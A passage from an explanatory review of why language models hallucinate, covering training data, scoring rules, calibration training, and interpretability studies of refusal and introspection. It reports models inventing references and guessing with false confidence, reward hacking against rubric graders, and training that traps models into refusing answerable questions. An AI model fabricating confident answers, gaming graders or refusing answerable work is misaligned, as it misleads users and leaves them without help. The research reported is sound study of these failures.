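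The singleton account does not easily explain invented references. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a typical article appears in indexes, on personal web pages and in the bibliographies of other articles. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet chatbots are notorious for making them up. Kalai and Vempala acknowledged this and suggested that models may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else. In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of the same titles. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but it means that invented references have a much less precise explanation than wrong birthdays do.

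A small experiment suggests how much repetition a model needs to reproduce a reference accurately. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, without web search, and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 were for papers that did not exist. Among the real papers, the model reproduced references more accurately for those with more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). It began to reproduce references reliably at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 it gave them almost word for word. It learned titles and first authors with the least repetition and needed far more for journal names and page numbers.

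Citation counts only approximate how often a reference appears in the training text, and the thresholds come from one model and one field. The setup also encouraged guessing. A shorter version of the study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), notes that the required format effectively ruled out "I don't know", although the instructions allowed the model to leave uncertain fields blank. Still, if accurate recall takes hundreds of citations, a fact can appear in the training text many times and still be unreliable.

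One of his examples shows why such errors are hard to spot. Asked for papers on a method of analysing customers' purchases, GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article that does not exist. The journal is real, two of the surnames appear on a real marketing paper, and the title begins like another real paper's. Every part was plausible because something similar appears in real references.

### Tests of the theory and its main assumption

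In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton account by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that choose each item based on the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 film facts listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate (the share of facts that appeared once) rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the hallucination rate could stay below the singleton rate without breaking the bound.

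They then trained four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on made-up biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations in the smallest T5 model by about 40%, and its accuracy on direct questions held up. The repetition made the model overconfident about material it had seen, so it generated unfamiliar statements less often.

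In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition by contrast increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8% to 10%. These models are tiny by current standards, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so the theory still needs an independent test on a large model.

Most of the simplifications in the theorems favor the model. They assume that the training text has no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask the same kinds of questions that appear in training. Relaxing any of these assumptions would probably raise the error rate. But the theorems also assume that the training text offers no clue to a missing fact, which works against the model. This is nearly true of birthdays but much less true of a person's native language, which a model can often guess from a name and a place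 of birth.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show how much the 2023 result depends on this assumption. In that framework, all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true, and a "fact" is any statement that the source of the text contains. A model trained on a sample of Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The framework thus assumes that a model cannot tell true from false beyond its training text, so critics cannot use the theorem as proof that models lack this ability.

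Under the same assumption, Das and Srivastava show that if a model gives substantial probability to statements outside its training text, it will very likely hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They call giving such statements substantial probability "innovation," and show that more training data alone cannot remove the errors as long as the model does this.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2023 assumptions leave a model almost no chance of stating a new truth. It replaces them with a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training text makes plausible but does not settle. If each candidate has a probability γ of being true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every hallucination on the frontier. This ratio is one if γ is 0.5 and nine if γ is 0.9.

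In experiments with two families of open-weight models, models trained to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and changes to DNA sequences with particular effects made more correct discoveries when their training sets contained more singletons. The same tendency to go beyond the training text produces both discoveries and hallucinations. A chemist can test a proposed formula in the laboratory, but someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday usually wants a date they don't have to check.

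### Why a learned claim carries no source

Real training text contains errors. It mixes court records and encyclopedias with rumor, satire and advertising, and ordinary pretraining penalizes prediction errors on all of it by the same formula. Suppose an official register gives a woman's birthday as 4 March, while five gossip sites have copied the date 9 March from one another. A model trained only on these six texts would get the lowest average penalty by giving 9 March a probability of 5/6 and 4 March a probability of 1/6. The formula has no term for the register's authority or for the five sites repeating a single mistake.

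Training also leaves no list of claims and their sources that anyone could use to correct this later. Each document slightly changes weights that billions of other texts also change, and only the combined effect remains. Hearsay and documented fact are both stored as tendencies to produce certain words. If a chatbot without a search tool names a source for a claim it learned in training, it generates the name in the same way as the claim, so the reference may be invented.

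Some traces of a source can survive. Many documents include a byline or a web address, and medical journals and gossip sites differ in style as well as in reliability. A model can learn these associations, so a question worded like an entry in a register might make 4 March more likely. But an association between a style and a claim is much weaker than knowing which document made the claim and how its author found out. The second charge is strongest here, because much of what a model learns in pretraining was once somebody's evidence but reaches the user as an expectation, without the supporting details.

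Developers can try to preserve the connection between what a model learns and the documents it learned it from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives every document in the pretraining text a unique identifier. In a later stage of training, the model practises answering questions and citing the identifier of the document that supports each answer. This stage covers only some of the documents, because writing practice examples for all of them would be expensive. The researchers then test whether the model can attribute knowledge from the remaining documents, which it saw only in pretraining.

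Users could look up an identifier, but the model has to generate it like any other text, so it can be wrong. Even a correct identifier doesn't show that the document was reliable. Kalai and Vempala mention that the model could instead consult a database of facts while it writes. They consider this worthwhile even if the database adds nothing to the training text, because a model may lack the capacity to store everything in that text.

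## How scoring teaches models to guess

Even after post-training, chatbots often guess when they should abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. Answering "I don't know" always scores zero, while answering "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses will outscore one that abstains. The Nature paper proves that abstaining is never the best choice on any test with right-or-wrong grading, because whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one has some chance of earning the point.

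*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the incentive to guess is stronger on multiple-choice tests. A random pick among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, even if the model knows nothing about the subject. A guess on an open question is worth something only if the model has at least some idea of the answer.

### What a penalty changes

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, and let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is

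p − L × (1 − p)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only if this is positive, which means

p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, and 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

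C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for a blank. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank 0.75 and an error 0, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, so leaving the question blank is again the better choice.

### The tests that developers use

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. SWE-bench, a programming test, scores a faulty repair the same as an admission that the model could not solve the problem. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also uses plain accuracy as its main measure.

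Even WildBench may favor guessing. It uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Under these instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer.

Scoring by accuracy can favor the less reliable model, as a comparison of two small OpenAI models shows. Kalai and colleagues tested the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about mostly obscure facts. They then repeated the test with an instruction to guess when unsure.

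| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

In the first comparison, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reported the same pattern in OpenAI's 2025 summary, with slightly different accuracy figures of 24% for o4-mini and 22% for GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

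The table also shows that GPT-5-mini had some usable information about which questions it could answer. When told to guess, it attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about six more right, which suggests it would have been wrong on roughly nine in ten of the questions it had declined. It was right on 43% of those it chose to answer, so it still answered many that it should have declined.

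### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics," in which each question comes with its scoring rule. To test the idea, they ran four larger models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without a simple check against hallucination. For the check, each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

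When the prompt contained only the question, the check reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the number of correct answers. A developer who added the check would lower the model's ranking under ordinary accuracy scoring.

| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Score with rule stated, no penalty | Score with rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
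| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

*The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a penalty, and are approximate.*

With the rule in the prompt, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, however, abstaining made no sense, so the model picked the better of its two answers. The gain there therefore comes from having a second attempt, which an accuracy test would reward anyway. The stated rule lets the system determine when to switch from abstaining to guessing.

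The models abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the prompt set 75% as the minimum for answering.

This experiment shows which version of a system would score higher on a test, but not that developers would build more cautious models if leaderboards changed their scoring. They plausibly would, since companies advertise these scores, but nobody in the experiment trained a model on the new rule.

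### When the score becomes the reward

The link is more direct when developers use right-or-wrong grading as the reward in training. Reasoning models learn largely this way. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the training algorithm makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so "I don't know" never earns more than a guess.

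In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. After ordinary training, which scored answers only as right or wrong, the model was correct 63% of the time, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. The two figures add up to 100, as one would expect if the model's stated confidence were close to 100% on every question.

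Its confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, the training barely changed accuracy but widened the confidence gap from 40 points to 46.

### How preference training can reward an assured tone

Many requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers also train chatbots on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A rater who doesn't know Kalai's birthday may well find a definite date more helpful than an admission of ignorance. If enough ratings favor definite answers in this way, the chatbot learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

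AI graders can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that they tend to favor longer replies, even when those replies contain errors, and often miss subtle factual mistakes. Checklists have a related weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzed 12,956 grading criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a reply should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid.

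Training on these checklists raised the share of "contain" criteria that replies met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The replies also grew longer and made more incorrect claims. These are correlations, but they fit a simple explanation: if a reply earns points for each item it mentions and seldom loses any for a false one, adding more items tends to raise its score.

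The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is still the GPT-4 charts OpenAI published in 2023. In a talk on the theory he co-authored with Kalai and others, Santosh Vempala pointed out that post-training reduces both hallucination and calibration. A model can therefore make fewer errors overall while its confidence becomes a worse guide to the errors that remain.

More recently, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used 500 multiple-choice questions to compare four families of open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. Accuracy barely changed between the copies trained on example replies and those then trained on preferences, but the amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points on average.

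Moon undid most of this damage simply by rescaling each model's probabilities with a single temperature setting. Afterward, calibration was about as good as before preference training, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well. In these models, preference training seems to have inflated confidence without erasing the information behind it. That supports the weak form of the first charge over the strong one, at least for multiple-choice questions and models of this size.

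### Why a warning in the prompt is not enough

If models have some information about their reliability, the simplest remedy would be to state the penalty for errors and let them decide when to answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this on 11 frontier models with school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed models to abstain and set a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, though they got more than 10% of the answers wrong.

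The four models in the Nature experiment did respond to the penalty, but too weakly. The type of question may explain the difference, because SimpleQA tests obscure facts that a model either recalls or does not, while a reasoning problem always includes information it can reason from.

Moon's main experiment shows how easily the effect of wording can be mistaken for the effect of stakes. He gave 12 versions of open models short factual questions with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it. The models responded to the offered phrase and hardly at all to the threshold. These models have at most 8 billion adjustable weights,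 and larger ones may do better. However, the abstention rate also changed by less than five points in eight other open models, the largest of which has 32 billion.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as penalties rose, but that their scores on Humanity's Last Exam could improve if software declined for them whenever their stated confidence was too low. How well this works depends on how reliable the confidence figures are. Moon calibrated such a filter on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, where it did worse at a 75% threshold than declining every question would have.

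### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtracts a penalty for an error. They first trained a small model on logic puzzles about who is lying. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

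On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-weight model trained with a penalty of 10 cut its wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. But it abstained on 34% of the problems, and its share of right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. It lost about 26 right answers per 100 problems to avoid fewer than nine wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of 1, the model answered 87.6% of the problems correctly and still reduced errors to 6.25%.

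Heavier penalties can make a model stop answering altogether. At a penalty of 20, the model in the puzzle experiment abstained on everything. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even when the model could answer some questions correctly. If answering loses points on average at the start, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on questions it would get right. Soon the model answers so rarely that training has almost no correct answers to reinforce.

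Developers usually add a term to the reward that keeps a model close to its earlier behavior, but Che and colleagues show that this term's effect weakens at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative toward zero, which looks like progress on a training chart. In their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. *KARL* (2026) describes the same failure as an "abstention trap", in which the model produces mostly errors and refusals early in training and settles into refusing before it has found the right answers.

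A common training shortcut can also change the penalty. Some algorithms sample a group of replies to the same question and rescale the rewards within the group. If only one reply attempts an answer and the rest abstain, rescaling keeps the sign of its reward but discards the size, so every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. In this situation, a developer who set the penalty to 4.5, for a confidence threshold of 82%, would be training the model to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

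### Training models to report their confidence

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always give an answer and a confidence figure, and that software decide afterwards whether to show the answer. For this to work, training has to make the figure honest. Damani and colleagues do it with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

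c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model outputs 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.2. Outputting 60% raises the average to 0.36, the highest possible for that answer. When the model's confidence matches the chance p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

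Both parts of the formula are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes the same loophole and identifies which combinations of rewards close it.

On HotpotQA, the new reward reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 points to 3, with accuracy at 62.1% instead of 63.0%. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The full method uses about 249 tokens per answer, compared with 92 for ordinary training, but a version that skips the written analysis uses 113 and has a gap of 9 points.

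The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. On the six other test sets, the gap was 21 points, less than half the conventionally trained model's gap but still large. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula in a different way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They first put a different threshold in each training prompt and rewarded a 4-billion-weight model for following it. The model did not adjust to the threshold, and it refused to answer too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence and averaged the penalty rule over every possible threshold. When all thresholds are equally likely, that average is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

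After training on mathematics, the small model solved 39.5% of 100 very hard problems, whereas GPT-5 solved 68%. But the small model was better at recognizing its failures. Given one right and one wrong answer, it assigned higher confidence to the right one about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5. The small model was no less accurate than after ordinary training.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration separately from facts. Their own test on SimpleQA only partly supports this. The small model ranked its answers better after training, but it got just 5.8% right, and its calibration error was still 0.46. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was close to that, at 0.45, but this is also a poor result, so matching it doesn't show that the small model had become well calibrated.

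Researchers haven't settled whether training should target the decision to abstain or the confidence behind it. Mohamadi and colleagues report that their penalty-trained models scored higher than a confidence-trained one whenever errors carried a penalty. However, they needed a separate model for each penalty, and a single model trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded to it only weakly. All of these experiments used small models, so they show that the methods can work but not how the methods would affect the largest commercial systems.

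### Objections to rewarding "I don't know"

People go to a chatbot for answers, so a company whose chatbot declines 63% of obscure questions, as GPT-5-mini did, may lose users to a chatbot that always answers. WildBench's low marks for unhelpful replies reflect a real preference, even if they also reward made-up answers. Refusals also have a drawback that error counts don't measure. A student checking homework can spot a bad answer and may prefer it to a refusal.

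Reporting confidence avoids some of this loss, because the user still gets the answer and can decide what to do with it. But it does not remove the false statement. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and would still hallucinate every time. Users who ignored the warning would be no better off. The three categories Kalai and colleagues use (right, wrong and abstained) also leave no place for a reply such as "I would guess 1974", which is often what a knowledgeable person would say.

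Real users almost never state a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues concede. This limits what open rubrics can measure, because a model may learn to be careful when the prompt mentions negative marks and keep guessing when it does not. The right confidence threshold for answering also depends on the stakes, which a chatbot has to infer from the request. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, but overstating how many people an elevator can carry could kill someone.

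One way to test for this is to apply the penalty without announcing it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this with products that answer questions from a company's documents. It deducts 4 points per error, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence, but the prompts do not mention the rule. The result shows how the product behaves for ordinary users. The score also depends on the evaluators' judgment that an error is four times as bad as a right answer is good, and a hospital and a travel agency would probably choose different penalties.

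## What a model registers internally about its own knowledge

Training can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer only if its internal state differs between those questions and the ones it can answer. Researchers have looked for this difference in the probabilities a model computes and in the activations of its layers.

A language model may contain a signal about its own reliability without acting on it, or act on the signal without being able to report it. Finding such a signal therefore does not settle whether the model fails at self-criticism. There is strong evidence that these signals exist and good evidence, in a few cases, that models act on them. The evidence that models can report them is much weaker.

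### Asking a model to grade its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The model first answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. A second prompt repeats the question with the model's answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The researchers then measure the probability that the model gives to (A), which they call P(True). This number comes directly from the model's scores for the next token, unlike confidence expressed in words.

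With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. On short questions, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. Larger models did better.

Models of every size were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when grading their own answers than when grading a smaller model's. A model produces an answer because that answer is probable given the question, so it also tends to rate that answer as plausible when grading it. The models also tended not to reject every option. When "none of the above" replaced the last choice in a multiple-choice test, accuracy and calibration both fell, and adding examples to the prompt did not fix this.

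### Predicting whether a model knows

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly before it gave any answer. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and recorded the fraction that were correct. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict this fraction from the question alone. They call the prediction P(IK), for "I know".

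A good predictor gives higher scores to questions the model can answer than to questions it can't, a property called discrimination. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer scores higher than a randomly chosen one it can't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor has an AUROC of 1. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so a predictor can rank questions well even if all its percentages are too low.

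| Questions in the test | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor worked well on new trivia questions, but on story completion it was only slightly better than chance and gave low scores to nearly everything. Training on more kinds of questions helped, including on the word problems, which were in neither training set. A developer therefore can't assume that a predictor built for one kind of question will work on another.

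It is also unclear how much of this is self-knowledge, because the predictor may have learned which questions are hard for everyone. An experienced teacher can similarly predict which exam questions a class will get wrong without knowing the individual students. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Predictors were only slightly better at predicting their own model's successes than the other model's. P(IK) also rose when the researchers put a text containing the answer in the prompt, so it depended on the information available to the model as well as on the question.

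### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Agreement between repeated answers, which Jacomy and Borra measured for birth dates, is harder to judge when one answer can have many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. In the simplest version of the method, the score is

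semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) ln p(m)

where p(m) is the share of sampled answers with meaning m. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. One asks for the capital of France, and the other for Adam Kalai's birthday.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy by wording | Entropy by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| "3 July" (4), "15 June" (3), "1 January" (3) | 1.09 | 1.09 |

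Counting wordings makes the two questions look equally uncertain. Grouping by meaning gives the first a score of zero because all ten answers agree.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy based on wording. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for today's largest models.

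The grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

These results show that the spread of a model's possible answers contains information about whether the model is right. But measuring semantic entropy requires software outside the model to collect and compare sampled answers, so the results don't show that a chatbot uses this information when it writes an ordinary reply.

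### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong, which they call confabulations. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model might sometimes name the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. But if the training text repeats a misconception often enough, the model may give the same wrong answer every time. The semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be if the model gave the right answer every time.

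Such errors are common. Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check missed about a third of the errors by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and two thirds of those by Claude Opus 4.5. Two guesses may sometimes have matched by chance, but GPT-4 got some of the birth dates in Jacomy and Borra's study wrong even when all 32 of its answers matched.

P(True) is unlikely to catch many of these errors either, because whatever makes the model likely to give a false answer probably also makes it likely to grade that answer as true. A classifier trained on labeled mistakes could in principle learn to spot them, but the people labeling the answers must know which ones are wrong, and they may share a widespread misconception.

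### Looking for doubt in the hidden states

A model's hidden states, or activations, are the numbers it computes in each layer. To test whether they contain information about the reliability of its answers, researchers run the model on many questions, record the hidden states, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden states. If the probe works on new questions, the hidden states contain that information.

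Farquhar and colleagues used such a classifier for comparison. It reached an average AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when trained on questions from a different dataset than the test questions. P(IK) showed the same weakness outside trivia.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, they found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It predicted errors about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary sentences about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

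The researchers excluded every question the model declined to answer, so on many of the questions it got wrong, the model answered despite an internal sign of trouble that was present before the first word of its reply. The information was there but did not stop the error, which is the weak form of the first charge.

A probe or feature may predict a model's errors even if the model doesn't use that signal when it answers. To show that the model does use it, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes.

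### How recognizing a name can switch off a refusal

Ferrando and colleagues studied features inside Gemma 2 models that respond to names. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" feature responded to both "Michael Joordan" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

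When the researchers strengthened this feature in the smaller model, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening a "known" feature had a smaller effect on refusals overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player the model had previously declined to discuss.

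Part of the mechanism lies in the model's later layers, where certain attention operations fetch facts associated with a name. These operations draw less on the name when the "unknown" feature is strong. The features were identified in the model before post-training, but they also affected its chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to declining to answer, rather than creating that signal. The effects were weaker in two larger models, with 8 and 9 billion weights.

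In 2025 Anthropic researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable commercial model. They traced which features influenced one another as the model answered particular questions, and found that it declines to answer by default. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the question-and-answer format alone activated a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened these, and the model responded with an apology that it had no record of him.

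When the researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, his name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When they artificially activated these features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the question about Jordan did not make the model refuse, and the interventions that did work often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

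Still, these experiments count against the strong form of the first charge, as Quattrociocchi and his co-authors state it. In these models, a refusal depended on an internal signal that usually distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and changing the signal changed the answer. This self-monitoring is very limited, but it is more than a habit of producing cautious phrases.

### A familiar name with missing facts

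The same mechanism can cause a model to invent an answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

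Karpathy's name weakly activated the "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the reply began as if a title would follow. The model then had to complete the sentence. Because it associated Karpathy with deep learning, a famous deep learning paper was a likely continuation. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

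The switch responded to the familiar name, although recognizing a name does not mean knowing a particular fact about the person. With the refusal switched off, Claude made up a title. If this explanation holds more widely, invented answers should be especially common for people and subjects of middling fame, which are familiar enough to switch off the refusal but which the model has not learned in detail. That would fit Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 got many details of less-cited papers wrong, but the researchers studying Claude traced only one case of this kind closely.

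### Can a model report what happens inside it?

Ferrando and colleagues tested this directly by asking Gemma 2 models whether they were sure they knew a given player, film, city or song, with "yes" or "no" as the only options. The models leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the "known" feature made "yes" only slightly more likely. The signal that controlled refusals had little influence on the models' answers about their own knowledge.

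A model's correct report of its internal state is weak evidence of introspection, because training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and a model can imitate them. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore put a known "thought" into a model and checked whether its report changed. Anthropic announced the results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the details.

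To obtain the pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to one of its layers, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly.

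Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injection also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", which is evidence against a simple bias toward agreement. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", even though the injected concept was "ocean". When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of the experiment, just two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

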